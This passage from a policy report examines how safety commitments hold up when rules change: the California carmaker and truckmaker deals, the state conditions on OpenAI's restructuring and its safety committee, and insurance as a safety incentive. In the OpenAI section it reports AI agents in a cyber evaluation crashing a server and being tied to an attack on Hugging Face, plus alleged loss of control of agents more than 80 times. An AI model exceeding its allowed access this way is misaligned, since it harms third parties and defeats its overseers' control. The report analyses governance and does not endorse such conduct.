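The expectation that the rules would change again probably mattered more at the start. When the companies made the deal, California was preparing to fight the rollback in court and a presidential election was just over a year away. A carmaker that prepared only for the weak rules could have been unready if either one brought back stricter rules. Once the signers had spent the money, they also had a reason to want the stricter rules back, since these would make their competitors spend as well. In 2022 leading carmakers supported California's waiver when new lawsuits challenged it.

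Both influences are temporary. In December 2025, Ford announced about $19.5 billion in charges as it cut back its plans for electric vehicles. Weak demand and the end of federal tax credits were part of the reason, so the decision doesn't show what Ford would have done if only the emission rules had changed. But Ford's contract with California couldn't have held it to those plans, because they concerned cars it would sell after 2026, which the contract didn't cover.

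### How truckmakers got out of a similar promise

The Clean Truck Partnership, a 2023 agreement between the main truck manufacturers and the same California regulator, is a harder test of whether such commitments last. The manufacturers promised to meet the state's standards even if someone successfully challenged its authority to set them. In return, the regulator gave them more time and relaxed some requirements.

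In June 2025 Congress also revoked California's permission for the truck rules. Two months later Daimler, International, Paccar and Volvo's truck company, which is separate from Volvo Cars, sued to escape the agreement. The FTC had been investigating the agreement on competition grounds and closed the case after the manufacturers disowned it. The Justice Department joined the truckmakers in court, arguing that a state can't use a contract to enforce an emission standard that federal law stops it from enforcing as a regulation. California sued the companies for breach in October. A few days later a federal judge issued a preliminary order stopping the state from enforcing the agreement.

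The truckmakers' promise was close to ideal as a commitment device because it covered the loss of the underlying rule. It still failed its first serious test, when the standards were expensive, most of the spending was still ahead, and the federal government was offering to help the companies get out. The carmakers were in a much easier position in 2025, with only one model year left.

A preliminary court order doesn't settle the law, and courts have sometimes enforced voluntary promises in areas where federal law preempts state regulation. In 1995 the Supreme Court let customers sue American Airlines over changes to its frequent-flyer program, although federal law barred states from regulating airline prices and services, because the airline had taken on the obligation itself. A regulator that offers a company easier rules in exchange for signing an agreement has a weaker case than a customer,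 because its contract looks more like regulation.

This is a problem for Stellantis, which was formed when Fiat Chrysler merged with the French carmaker PSA. In 2024, Stellantis signed its own agreement with California, promising to meet the state's electric-car targets through 2030 even if a court or the federal government stopped the state from enforcing them.

### Why OpenAI needed the states' consent

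OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit business that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control, which would have made raising money easier.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, supervise charities in their states, and they pressed OpenAI to change its restructuring plan. In Delaware, the attorney general also represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would still control the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter.

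Both officials accepted this plan in October 2025, with conditions. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists Delaware's terms. California and OpenAI signed a contract, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Department of Justice, 2025). The two sets of terms are very similar.

### The safety terms

The most important power belongs to the Safety and Security Committee, a group of the nonprofit's directors. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI also promised a contract between the nonprofit and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

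The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever safety information its directors get.

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary company might have to explain to investors why they delayed a profitable product for a year over safety concerns, but OpenAI's directors can answer that their charter prohibited them from considering the lost profit.

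But the duty doesn't specify how cautious they must be. Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A director who agreed with them could vote to release a risky model quickly, sincerely believing that this served the mission. It would be very difficult to prove that the director was motivated by money.

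In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said he had obtained concessions ensuring that safety "will be prioritized". Most of the terms specify who makes safety decisions, and few require OpenAI to spend anything.

| Term | Does it require spending? |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safeguards or stop a release | Only when the committee uses the power |
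| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | No |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge | Yes, but with no minimum |
| OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers and others | Yes, but with no minimum |
| The company reports publicly on its mission every year, and senior people meet California officials regularly | A little |

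If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what resources it is reasonable for the company to supply, the nonprofit's board decides. The company also can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The committee could therefore, in principle, demand a team of engineers and enough computing power to test models itself. However, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be imposing the expense on a company they help govern.

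A power to stop a release can be more useful than a spending minimum, because the committee can use it against dangers that nobody foresaw. The committee can also require more of OpenAI than state law does. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, as Anthropic had done. Critics point out that this document leaves out a promise from OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework to stop developing a model once it reaches critical capabilities. The committee could still require OpenAI to stop in that case.

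### How the terms could end

The California agreement has no expiry date and can end only if both sides consent in writing, so under its terms it lasts much longer than the carmakers' contracts. It also names the San Francisco Superior Court as the place to settle disputes.

The nonprofit's control is less permanent. It depends on a special class of shares that lets the nonprofit appoint the company's directors, and the nonprofit's board may give those shares up. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in the rights of those shares. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the proposal, but the agreement gives him no veto, so to stop the change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court within those 21 days.

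The notice requirements are looser for two of the main safety terms. OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no number of days. The 21-day list also omits the charter clause that requires directors to consider only the mission on safety issues. Removing that clause might still breach the agreement, and Delaware has a broader right to be told about significant governance changes.

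All this would matter more if OpenAI listed on the stock market, because new shareholders would have more reason to press for ordinary corporate control. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), run by lawyers from two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive a listing.

The agreement contains no penalty for a breach. A court could order OpenAI to keep its promise, but the order might come late. If a firm saves 80 a year by dropping a safeguard and a court makes it restore the safeguard after six months, the firm has saved 40. Even if it knew it would lose in court, breaking the promise was profitable unless the case cost it at least 40 in legal fees and lost trust. If the chance of a lawsuit was 50%, the firm could expect to save 60 over the year, so the case would have to cost 120 to deter it. A fixed penalty in the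 agreement could have imposed that cost.

Bonta's consent relied on OpenAI having given him accurate information, so he might be able to withdraw it if OpenAI had misled him. But unwinding the restructuring would hurt investors and employees who had done nothing wrong, so a court would probably look for a milder remedy.

### Comparing the two kinds of agreement

| | Carmakers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
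| Main duty | Cut emissions by a set amount each year | Follow a decision process, guided by the mission |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Emission tests and sales figures | Records of board decisions, most of them private |
| Who would sue | California's air regulator | California's attorney general, with Delaware's holding separate terms |
| Duration | Model years 2021 to 2026 | Indefinite |
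| How federal law could interfere | Federal control of vehicle standards | A future law that limits state oversight of AI developers |

The carmakers' duty is much easier to enforce than OpenAI's, because a court can measure emissions but would struggle to measure devotion to a mission. Precise terms suited cars because carmakers and regulators knew in 2019 roughly what engines and batteries could do by 2026. AI changes too fast for such terms, so an agreement meant to last needed a way for people to decide later what it required.

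The two approaches could work together. OpenAI could have promised the committee a minimum number of staff, early access to every new model and immediate notice of serious incidents. Those duties are precise and would have stayed useful as models improved.

New officials could weaken either kind of agreement. A new attorney general in California can't cancel the memorandum alone, but could agree with OpenAI to end it, or never sue to enforce it. Delaware's separate conditions offer some protection, since officials in both states would have to lose interest in enforcement. But Jennings and Bonta are both Democrats, and political changes could affect their offices at the same time. Other states have no such agreement to enforce, so Pennsylvania's attorney general had to rely on his ordinary powers when the state joined a coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI in August 2026 (Pennsylvania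 Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

Federal law is a smaller threat to OpenAI's agreement than it was to the truckmakers'. The states' authority over OpenAI comes from charity law, which the federal government has mostly left to them, and the FRONTIER Act's ban on new state obligations concerns transparency, audits and incident reports. A broader federal law could still override the agreement. The US Constitution restricts a state's power to cancel contracts by passing a law, but that restriction doesn't apply to Congress.

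### The committee's first year

Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody at the company had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI has given something up because of the conditions. It is encouraging, but there is little public information about which models the committee delayed, or for how long. The committee also had the power to delay models before October 2025, so the delays might have happened without any agreement.

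The attack on Hugging Face in July was a more serious test. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Some of its monitoring systems weren't running on those evaluations.

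A power to stop releases does little good when a model causes harm before release. The committee's wider authority over development could have covered these evaluations, but only if someone had told it about the warning signs. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, but has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the conditions in September. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more, mostly because nothing suggested otherwise. It rated three as potentially breached, including the duties to consider only the mission and to give the nonprofit enough resources. The group is a critic of OpenAI, but its assessment is more useful because it also gives the company credit.

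The group's complaint about resources seems the most important. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the group found no public sign that the nonprofit had staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Jennings and Bonta described their agreements differently. Directors who meet occasionally and rely on the company for information can question a planned release, but they can't easily notice when a test goes wrong between meetings.

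OpenAI has carried out the precise terms more reliably. It had a year to appoint another director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That criticism is fair, but OpenAI did keep its specific promise, which required only one more independent director.

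### Why California sued under other laws

Critics had asked Bonta to revisit the deal even before the attack. In May 2026 a coalition including the Economic Security Project argued that new evidence of governance failures showed the agreement didn't adequately protect the nonprofit's mission.

Bonta opened an investigation in September and later served a subpoena. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported, a year after Delaware approved the restructuring, that the state's Justice Department had served one too. On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in the San Francisco Superior Court, which their agreement names for disputes.

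But the state brought its two claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, rather than suing for breach of that agreement. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

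These laws probably suit the state better, because Bonta doesn't have to prove what the directors were thinking or what the mission required of them, and he can ask for money, which the agreement doesn't provide for. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists the remedies he wants, including court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, but they would reach $2.5 billion per defendant if a court counted every customer OpenAI had misled and there were a million of them.

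To keep California informed, the agreement also requires OpenAI to make senior people available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. Bonta nevertheless had to issue subpoenas, and he accuses OpenAI of answering them with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the promised meetings were a poor substitute for a right to inspect records.

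OpenAI denies that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major lab has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

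## Insurance: the nuclear precedent and cover for AI developers

California's agreement with OpenAI works only while state officials are willing to enforce it. An insurer has a more direct reason to check a company's safeguards, because it pays when something goes wrong. It may therefore keep checking after a government repeals its safety rules. American nuclear plants have had this kind of private supervision for more than 40 years. AI developers have very little of it, mainly because insurers will sell them very little cover.

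Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else bears part of the loss, an effect called moral hazard. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's demands increase the company's care by more than the coverage reduces it.

### How an insurer enforces a safeguard

An insurer can charge a company less if it has a safeguard, or refuse to cover a company that lacks it. Many cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs more than a password. An insurer can also send inspectors and reject a claim if the company broke the terms of its policy. The threat of rejection is strong, but carrying it out may leave victims without compensation.

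Losing cover altogether can put a company out of business. In 2012 the United States and its European allies barred tankers carrying Iranian crude from getting liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require. The ships could no longer unload, and Iran's oil exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. But the threat works only if a port, a customer or a law requires insurance, because otherwise a company can trade without it and save the premium.

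### What a safeguard is worth in premiums

In an invented example, an AI developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a serious accident, and a safeguard would cut that to 1%. The developer has $5 billion of liability cover, and its insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. Keeping the safeguard therefore saves the developer $50 million a year in premiums, even if no law requires it.

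If the accident would cost $100 billion, however, the safeguard prevents an average of $1 billion of harm a year, but lowers the premium by only 5% of that, or $50 million. A safeguard that cost $200 million a year would be well worth it for the public, but the lower premium would pay for only a quarter of it.

A developer also has its own assets to lose. The table shows the safeguard's annual value to the developer, counting both those assets and the premium.

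| Developer's assets | Cost of the accident | No insurance | $5 billion of cover at a fixed premium | $5 billion of cover at a premium that reflects the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| $20 billion | $100 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $250 million |
| $1 billion | $5 billion | $10 million | $0 | $50 million |

In the first row, a fixed premium removes the developer's entire financial reason to have the safeguard. An accurate premium restores that reason but doesn't strengthen it. Insurance does more in the other two rows, where the developer is what economists call judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay for all the harm itself. The small developer can lose only $1 billion however bad the accident is, so it has little reason to buy $5 billion of cover voluntarily, which is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

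In the report's opening example, the safeguard costs 50 a year to run and another 30 in lost sales if rivals have dropped theirs. If these figures are in millions of dollars, a premium saving of $50 million covers the running cost but not the lost sales. The saving would do more to keep the safeguard in place if rivals had to insure too, because they would also pay higher premiums if they dropped theirs.

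### The law that insurance depends on

A liability insurer charges for the lawsuits a company might lose, so all of this depends on victims still being able to sue. If a legislature capped the developer's liability at $1 billion, the premium saving would fall from $50 million to $10 million. If it abolished liability, the saving would disappear, probably at the next renewal, since insurers usually sell this cover a year at a time.

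Liability law is likely to outlast most AI safety rules. American courts have built much of it over generations, and repealing a safety statute doesn't normally stop people from suing. But a repeal could weaken liability indirectly. If every developer then dropped a safeguard, each would look less negligent compared with the others, and insurers would have less reason to charge more for its absence. A court could still find them all careless, as in the tugboat case, but insurers can't count on that.

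In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) prefers strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if nobody can show it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a dominant insurer may want every client to meet the industry's standard but has less interest in research that would raise that standard, because clients that didn't meet the new one could become liable.

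Uncertainty about the law can also drive insurers away. The American market for liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. One lesson, Trout notes, was that insurers need law to change slowly and predictably so that they can set prices and tell which safety measures are worth paying for. AI law has changed quickly and unpredictably. The EU, for example, abandoned an AI liability directive that would have given people harmed by AI the same protection as people harmed by other technologies, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025).

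### How nuclear plants share the cost of an accident

In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to cover such a new risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires plant owners to buy insurance and limits what they can owe. In exchange, the owners take on all liability for harm to the public. After a severe release of radiation, they must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to work out which supplier or contractor was at fault.

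Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums, which Congress requires the regulator to adjust for inflation every five years.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion |
| Surcharge on the second layer | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
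| Anything further | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. The second layer consists of "retrospective premiums", which owners pay only if an accident somewhere exhausts the first layer. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. To protect the owners' finances, the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount could take more than six years.

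These shared bills give every owner a reason to worry about the others' safety. But they do little to discipline the owner at fault, which pays the same amount per reactor as everyone else. If it has only one reactor, it pays about 1% of the second layer.

No American accident has come close to using the second layer. Insurers' largest payout, about $71 million in claims and legal costs, followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families sent back what they hadn't spent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

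### Inspectors from other plants

The accident at Three Mile Island did much more damage to the plant's owner than to the public. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the owner's property insurance covered only about $300 million. Other utilities saw that one badly run plant could bankrupt its owner and turn the country against the whole industry.

In 1979, nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The next year they founded a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that is now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL covers damage to the plants, while a separate pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and cleaning up each site, and only NEIL sells it.

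INPO's inspection teams include engineers on loan from other utilities. The teams rate each plant, and the heads of the utilities learn how their plants compare. NEIL makes membership of INPO a condition of cover and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore lose its insurance, which its federal licence requires.

The premium is probably the weakest incentive in this arrangement. American Nuclear Insurers charges an average of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. A large reactor that sells its electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns nearly that much in a day. Even if the insurer doubled the premium, the owner would care far more about avoiding a shutdown or the disapproval of other executives.

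Disapproval may not be enough either. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant for years, as the political scientist Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), but the owner hadn't fixed the problems. In early 1988 INPO sent the owner's board a scathing report, and the company's top executives left. INPO seems to have had the power to force a change only after the government had closed the plant.

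The nuclear case therefore shows that private inspectors, backed by a regulator's powers, can find problems the regulator has missed and press for more than the law requires. It doesn't show that insurance can replace a safety regulator.

### Whether insurance made reactors safer

Nuclear insurers have been good at judging risk. Trout cites a 1981 study which calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned study from 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers also inspect and score plants, and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their scores tend to agree with those of the government's inspectors and INPO.

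However, an insurer can measure danger accurately without reducing it. American reactors became much more reliable, going from less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. The insurers and INPO may have contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because over the same period the government tightened its rules, operators gained experience, and new electricity markets rewarded plants that kept running.

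Better evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Michigan used to have a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, so owners had little reason to replace old tanks. When the fund closed, owners needed private insurance, and insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. Their study compares one kind of insurance with another, so it is stronger evidence for the value of accurate premiums than for insurance in general.

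Trout also cites less encouraging evidence. A study of American drivers found strong signs of moral hazard from car insurance, and insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to increase the harm. Insurance has worked better for large accidents such as oil spills, where a single claim can hurt the insurer badly.

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that its limit on liability made reactor owners less careful. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, several times what American owners would have to pay for an accident at one reactor. For an accident involving three reactors, as at Fukushima, the Congressional Research Service puts the limit at $47.8 billion. In the invented example, a $5 billion cap on liability would reduce what the safeguard is worth to the $20 billion developer from $250 million a year to $50 million.

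The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the cap was worth about $22 million per reactor a year to plant owners. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes put it at about $2.3 million. The gap reflects how little anyone knows about the chance of a very severe accident. Neither figure shows whether owners spent less on safety because of the cap.

Reactor owners had a strong reason to be careful despite the cap on their liability, because a meltdown destroys their own reactor. At Three Mile Island, the cleanup alone cost about 14 times what insurers paid for harm to the public. The cap probably made the most difference to precautions against the very worst accidents, where most of the extra harm falls on other people. A similar cap could do more damage in AI, because a model that helps someone attack a power grid is still intact afterwards, and its developer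 may be able to fix the flaw and keep selling it.

### When insurance works as regulation

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company didn't fund the research, but the paper's support for compulsory cover still warrants some caution. The paper examines what might be making an industry too careless, and then whether insurers have the means and motive to correct it.

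Trout concludes that insurers have most to offer when a rare disaster would hurt people who aren't the company's customers. People living near a chemical plant can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can when a product is faulty. Managers also find rare disasters easy to ignore, whereas an insurer that might have to pay for one has to think about it every year.

The paper finds that frontier AI fits this description well. Developers are racing for market share, and each gets only part of the benefit from its own safety research because rivals can copy it. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Start-up founders tend to be optimistic, and the company that builds a powerful system first may be the one that most underestimated the danger.

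Trout's argument depends less than one might expect on companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause. Trout puts the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, but many start-ups couldn't. In 2025 Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, but both have since become much richer. Even a very large company, though, might not have enough money to pay for an accident costing hundreds of billions.

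The AI industry meets fewer of the conditions under which insurers do this well. Insurers work hardest at it when they have large sums at stake with a few clients, specialise in one industry, can rely on clear liability law and don't fear that a competitor will undercut them. Mutuals tend to do best, because their policyholders gain from every accident they avoid and can put pressure on one another. Trout expects none of this to arise in AI without government intervention.

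### What AI developers can buy

Most businesses that use AI have had some insurance for it by default, because general policies written before the technology spread don't mention it. But in late 2025 AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. In 2026 more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions. By April state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a report by The Information that CSIS cites.

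An insurer with an approved exclusion can remove AI cover but doesn't have to. CSIS nevertheless expects exclusions to become the norm, possibly from the next round of renewals. It calls this "regulating by withdrawal", because an insurer that excludes AI altogether never tells its clients which safeguards would qualify them for cover.

A few specialists do offer that bargain. Before covering a client, Beazley's underwriters ask how it governs its AI. Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool and insures the tool's performance. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. But these insurers will cover at most about $25–50 million per client.

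The largest developers can buy more cover, but far too little for a catastrophe. CSIS reports that OpenAI can get about $300 million. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements. Neither company could rely on an ordinary policy to cover the worst accidents, because insurers usually exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure.

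The safeguard in the invented example would save only $3 million a year in premiums with $300 million of cover, and $500,000 with $50 million. Insurance on this scale gives a large developer almost no reason to keep an expensive safeguard.

The exclusions could still affect developers through their customers. CSIS notes that developers limit their liability by contract, which leaves the remaining risk with the businesses that use their models. If those businesses can't insure it, they may demand safer models or better terms. Riedenstein is fairly hopeful, and argues that insurers' withdrawal gives the industry a reason to develop clear safety standards. But a bank choosing a chatbot will worry much more about wrong answers to its customers than about whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Customer pressure will therefore probably support safeguards for ordinary products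 but do little for the costliest commitments.

### What happened with cyber insurance

The insurers moving into AI are largely copying what they did with cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurance did little to reduce clients' risk.

Cyber insurers started with poor data because companies often kept attacks secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose so sharply that insurers doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. AI developers can hide accidents too, and every new model may fail in new ways.

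Competition made the problem worse, because an insurer that inspected a client's security thoroughly risked losing the client to a rival. Many insurers used questionnaires instead, which miss important details such as whether a company has set up its encryption properly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid the same premium.

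Some insurers also protected their clients from lawsuits rather than from attacks. The lawyers they supplied after an incident sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the record helped someone sue. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but made it harder to learn which safeguards worked.

Trout gives a more favourable account. Cyber insurers took in far more in premiums than they paid out in 2017, even though the NotPetya attack alone cost them about $3 billion. But insurers can profit without making their clients safer, and Trout admits that the profits also reflect low coverage limits and extensive exclusions. Riedenstein credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, which is better evidence that insurance improves security. It suggests that insurers do best with a simple safeguard that they can check easily.

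Insurers may not need precise data to do some good in AI. Nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from but judged the risk better than the government's study did. Even a crude premium that rises with the size of a developer's operations makes rapid expansion more expensive, though it doesn't reward safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments collected the missing data first, so they support the incident reporting in California's SB 53. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents modelled on the one for aviation. Both ideas would help insurers whether or not AI insurance becomes compulsory.

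### One failure and a thousand claims

Correlated losses would remain a problem even with better data. In another invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $5 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year, costing $50 million, and will almost never see more than 20. If all the businesses use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion in the other. The average annual cost is the same, but the insurer now needs $5 billion in reserve to be able to pay every claim.

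Thousands of companies rely on a few developers' models, and CSIS thinks no insurer has found a credible price for the risk this creates. Insurers can respond by holding more capital, which raises premiums, or by limiting their cover, which weakens their reason to check safeguards. Nuclear plants are different because a meltdown at one doesn't usually cause meltdowns elsewhere, so the other owners are still earning money when they are billed for the damage.

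Insurance is useless against human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim. Trout responds that precautions against smaller disasters should also help prevent the largest ones. That seems plausible for security against model theft, but less so for a danger that would arrive without smaller accidents as a warning.

### Making developers insure

Trout compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory. In the first, many companies must carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, and can choose almost any insurer. Trout expects this to achieve little. Insurers would compete for business and wait to learn about the risk from claims, and the largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. A captive has no independent reason to object when its owner drops a safeguard.

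In the second, only the few developers at the frontier must insure, and only against specified catastrophes. Each needs at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer and can't use a captive. Trout estimates that insurers might charge 6–10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and would refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Even at those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year.

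Since no insurer would sell that much cover, Trout wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL. If they didn't, the government would make insurers form a joint pool, which would charge more. Either the mutual or the pool would probably have a monopoly, so it could insist on strict inspections without losing clients to a laxer competitor.

Sharing accident costs could give developers in a small AI mutual an even stronger reason to inspect one another closely than nuclear operators have. If five developers each agreed to pay up to $2 billion after any member's accident, the mutual could draw on $10 billion, and each member would bear a fifth of the cost of a rival's mistake, compared with about 1% for the owner of one reactor in the nuclear scheme.

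AI developers would also have good reason to keep rivals' engineers out, because they compete directly and their methods are among their most valuable property. In 1979, by contrast, most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete with one another for customers, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from those customers. A mutual could use its own inspectors, or an outside evaluator such as METR, and tell members only whether a developer met the conditions of cover. This would also be safer under antitrust law than letting rivals' engineers compare their plans.

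More modestly, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions and buy only from developers that have explicit AI cover. A government could put the cover requirement in its contracts without a new law, but the next administration could remove it just as easily.

CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled partly on Price-Anderson. It also proposes licensed organisations that would verify companies' safeguards for insurers. A backstop could persuade insurers to offer more cover, but one that charged every developer the same would repeat the mistake of Michigan's fuel tank fund. Trout suggests that the government charge more for riskier systems, which would give developers a reason to keep their safeguards even against losses that no private insurer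 would cover.

A legislature can repeal a duty to insure, and SB 53 doesn't include one. If Congress created such a duty and later repealed it, developers could let their policies lapse and save the premiums. A mutual could guard against this by having its members sign up for several years at a time and pay a large fee if they left early. Members would then have to keep meeting its safety conditions for a while after the repeal, provided that liability law still gave the mutual a reason to impose them.

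## Government guarantees against policy reversal

A reversal guarantee compensates a firm that has paid for a safeguard if the law that made it worthwhile is later repealed. Liability insurance doesn't cover this loss because it pays only after an accident. In the opening example, a guarantee that paid 70 on repeal was enough to make a firm install a safeguard immediately instead of waiting.

Governments have given guarantees of this kind to savings banks, builders of nuclear plants and manufacturers that cut their carbon emissions. Only the savings banks' guarantee was not written down clearly, and the banks spent up to 26 years disputing with the government what it was worth.

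### The promise to the savings banks

In the early 1980s, hundreds of American savings banks, or thrifts, failed. They had made long mortgage loans at low fixed rates and now had to pay depositors much higher rates. The government had insured the deposits but didn't have enough money to close every failed thrift, so regulators asked healthy thrifts to take over the failed ones.

The Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corporation et al.* (1996) concerned three of these deals. In the largest, a thrift called Glendale took over in 1981 a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Glendale's net worth was $277 million, so the merger would have left it insolvent by about $460 million.

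The regulators solved this through accounting. They let Glendale record the shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill" and count it towards the capital that thrifts had to hold. Goodwill normally means the extra amount a buyer pays for things like a loyal customer base, but here it was the amount by which the Florida thrift's liabilities exceeded its assets. Glendale could write it off over 40 years. This promise saved the government from having to close the Florida thrift, which would have cost about $800 million.

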